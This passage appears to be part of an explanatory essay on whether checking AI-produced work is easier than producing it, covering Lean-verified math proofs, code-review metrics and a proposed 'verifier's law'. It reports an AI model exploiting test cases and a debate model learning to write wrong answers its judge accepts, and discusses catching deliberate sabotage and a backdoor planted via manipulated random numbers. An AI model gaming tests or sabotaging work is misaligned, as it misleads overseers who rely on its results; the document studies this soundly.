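In 2024 Wentworth compared his views with Christiano's and guessed that their main disagreement was about how easy checking is. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. Someone might get a sore neck from a badly placed screen, for example, without connecting the two. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Leike gives a similar example in his essay. Many nutritional supplements don't contain what their labels claim, and a buyer would need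 a laboratory to find out.

Wentworth expects the same problem in delegated alignment research, where people will receive work with flaws they don't know to look for. Even if nearly everything else about the work is easy to check, one property that nobody can check can be enough to block delegation if safety depends on it.

Several commenters thought he had addressed a different claim. They said Christiano had claimed that checking is easier than making, not that it is easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator matters to this comparison only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. The argument works well for buying refrigerators but is weaker for AI systems, because a flawed refrigerator is usually better than none, while an AI system with a dangerous flaw may not be.

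It also matters how much easier checking is than doing. *Note on something from the superalignment section* objects that even if evaluating AI research is slightly easier than doing it, this may not make much difference to whether people can automate it.

Checking the flaws that an assistant reports also does not show how many it missed. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an assistant has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find about 18, and people can confirm and fix them all, but the chance that none remain is only 12 per cent. A second assistant with the same success rate would raise this to 82 per cent if its misses were unrelated to the first one's. If both miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 12 per cent.

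Christiano accepts that proving arbitrary software secure is much harder than writing secure software. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a defender has to look everywhere. But he thinks a meaningful chance of catching deliberate sabotage is enough for delegation. If people have a 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, for example, they have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one out of 30. That helps only if the attempts they miss before the first catch do limited damage.

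Wentworth doubts that people can always confirm a flaw once someone has shown it to them. He gives the example of juries, which he says are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers point out the errors in each other's arguments. Another commenter replied that this unreliability might have other causes, such as judges explaining the rules badly or jurors ignoring them.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, making has another advantage, because the maker can stay within what they understand while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. A programmer who knows only simple loops can write a working program, but may not be able to follow a colleague's clever one when reviewing it. Christiano suggests sending back confusing code, but that doesn't help when the reviewer wrongly thinks they understand the code.

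### Why is a refrigerator hard to choose?

In a 2022 post, Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He has no idea how to write a formula that is true only of the best one, and concludes that the problem is not in NP.

A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem. Counting the solutions to a formula may take trillions of years, but the right answer is precisely defined, whereas nobody has defined the best refrigerator for Wentworth. If he had a quick way to score any refrigerator, he could score all 50 in a shop and buy the one with the highest score. His only difficulty is that he has no such scoring method, and a faster computer wouldn't give him one.

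The commenter is right that complexity classes have little to do with this, but that doesn't make the refrigerator any easier to check. Wentworth also imagines an AI system giving him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best. Every step might follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions also have to describe what he values. If they include running costs but leave out noise, the proof could be valid even though the refrigerator is too loud for him to sleep.

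Talking to an expert may help someone work out what they want. Another commenter compared this to a customer who orders an app but has only a vague idea of it. The customer can reject many versions and still not know what to ask for, so they depend on the programmer to suggest the right questions.

Sometimes the goal is clear but the checker lacks information. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each build one part of a product, which fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, a worker may not know whether their part caused the failure, because finding out would be a large project in itself.

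### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics avoids many of these problems, because mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

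About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. As with proof-carrying code, a program checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

#### What the check guarantees

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, provided that Lean's own checking program is correct. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement says what the mathematician meant. Here is a short example in Lean:

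```
def Semiprime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ p q, 1 < p ∧ 1 < q ∧ n = p * q

theorem semiprime_105 : Semiprime 105 :=
  ⟨7, 15, by decide⟩
```

The theorem appears to prove that 105 is a semiprime, which is false. Like the careless checker in the first section, the definition doesn't require *p* and *q* to be prime. The proof is valid for that definition, so Lean accepts it.

Lean gives no warning about a mistake like this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which examines an earlier OpenAI release, calls the result a theorem that is "true and off target". Other problems are easier to find. Searching the files will show whether the author added new axioms or used "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap in a proof.

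Reading a theorem's statement can be far less work than reading its proof. One manuscript in the October release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of primes, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that the theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can therefore check what it proves. But four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

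Even a correct Lean proof may not match the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 hours formalising and checking it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that their arguments differ. At one step, the paper takes out the fourth power of a function and relies on a published result, while the Lean proof takes out the square and doesn't need that result.

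Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two separate proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is correct, and people would read that argument to understand why the theorem is true.

#### What outside checking has found

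After a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts found it. By late November, OpenAI had also corrected flaws that invalidated the conclusions of other manuscripts.

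The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI changed on the first day are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because it is unclear how many of the others anyone had examined closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half of the total.

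People have struggled to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant and that only one had been through Lean. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof doesn't make a manuscript easier to understand, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that it doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

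The shortage of formal proofs may not last. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts agreed that they had succeeded. By November the same job took 30 hours. The agents wrote about 13 million lines of code, but the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Newer results often depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could be wrong.

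OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including the 3-SAT algorithm from an earlier section, which it published with a Lean proof. Three specialists are examining it, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis the algorithm would refute. They have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify the result, according to Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept that proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, so nobody else could check it.

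### Code that reviewers have accepted

A short statement usually can't cover everything users want from a piece of software. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor for part of an app and receiving a lot of C code. He wants to know that it does what he intended and has no security holes. Formal verification could in principle establish both, but writing down exactly what he wants could take as long as writing the code.

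Most teams rely on reviewers, tests and experience instead. They can count how many changes reviewers accept into the program, or merge, and how many they later undo, or revert. Suppose reviewers merge 800 of 1,000 changes by an AI system, a merge rate of 80 per cent, and later revert eight of those 800, a revert rate of 1 per cent. The other 792 merged changes could all be sound, or 72 of them could have faults that nobody has noticed.

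Programmers often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first one, so the revert rate can be low even when they have found many faults. They also revert sound code, for example when plans change. A merge shows that the reviewer was satisfied, which isn't evidence that the code is free of faults the reviewer couldn't see.

Leike's 2023 talk describes a better way to measure what reviewers miss. Researchers plant flaws in some pieces of work, then test how many of these flaws people find with and without help. If reviewers find 30 out of 50 planted flaws, they probably miss about 40 per cent of similar ones. If they have also found 90 natural flaws, a rough estimate is 150 natural flaws in total, with 60 still to be found. This estimate is too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the natural ones, and Leike acknowledged that people tend to plant easy ones.

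Running the program is another way to find faults, and it gives software an advantage over many kinds of work. But if the code might be malicious, people may have to review it before they can safely run it. In his 2022 essay, Leike says it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. His example is training code with a manipulated source of random numbers, which can plant a backdoor in a model. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible has no reason to look for it.

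Delegating work to AI would save people little effort if they had to rewrite everything it produced. They are delegating more and more of their work. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic's Claude Code now writes almost all of his team's research code.

### Does ease of checking determine what AI can learn?

AI developers use automatic checks during training as well as afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

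- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the checker at once.
- The score closely follows the solution's real quality.
- The score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works on such problems by repeatedly proposing solutions, scoring them and improving the best.

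Checkable tasks are probably easier to train on, since a model can't learn from a score that nobody can calculate. Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But, as he says, benchmarks become popular only if they are easy to check, so we can't infer from them how well AI would have done on other tasks. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable problems, and its defenders can say that any problem AI fails to solve was not solvable.

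Factoring shows how much the fifth condition matters. It meets the first four almost perfectly, but a near miss gives little information about the answer. Someone trying to factor 2,021,027 might propose 1000 × 2021, which is only 27 too small. The prime factors are 1009 and 2003, so neither guess is right, and reducing the error from 27 to 26 wouldn't bring the guesses any closer to them. When answers are easy to check, a model has a clear goal, but the checks don't always show it how to improve a wrong answer.

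Checking can also seem easier than it is. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can verify that it displays photographs, but not that it keeps passwords safe.

#### Training for what the checker can see

Wei recommends preparing tests in advance to make checking quicker, but a wrong program can pass them. Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises semiprimes, and tests it on 91, 97 and 105. A program that prints "yes" for 91 and "no" for every other number passes all three tests. If a model makes 100 attempts in training, and two solve the problem properly while six use this trick, three quarters of the attempts that pass use the trick, and training will reinforce it.

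Leike reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, often exploited test cases in this way. In the debate experiment from an earlier section, a model trained without a critic similarly learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted. Better tests reduce the problem, but training still gives no direct reward for qualities that the checker can't detect. Wentworth's manufacturers face the same incentive when buyers can't see a fault.

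Leike's team did much of its 2025 research on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress on them. He thinks people could work around this by writing down what good research looks like, training models to meet that description, and revising it whenever the models find a way to cheat. They could also have models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results several times. He expects people can follow the work of an AI researcher at about human level, because it is in their own field, but says nobody yet knows how to supervise systems whose actions people can't understand.

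A commenter on his 2026 essay replied that judgment isn't a part of research that people can check separately. A model makes dozens of small choices in a single project, such as how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Repeating the experiment would confirm the results the model reported but wouldn't necessarily reveal a pattern it left out.
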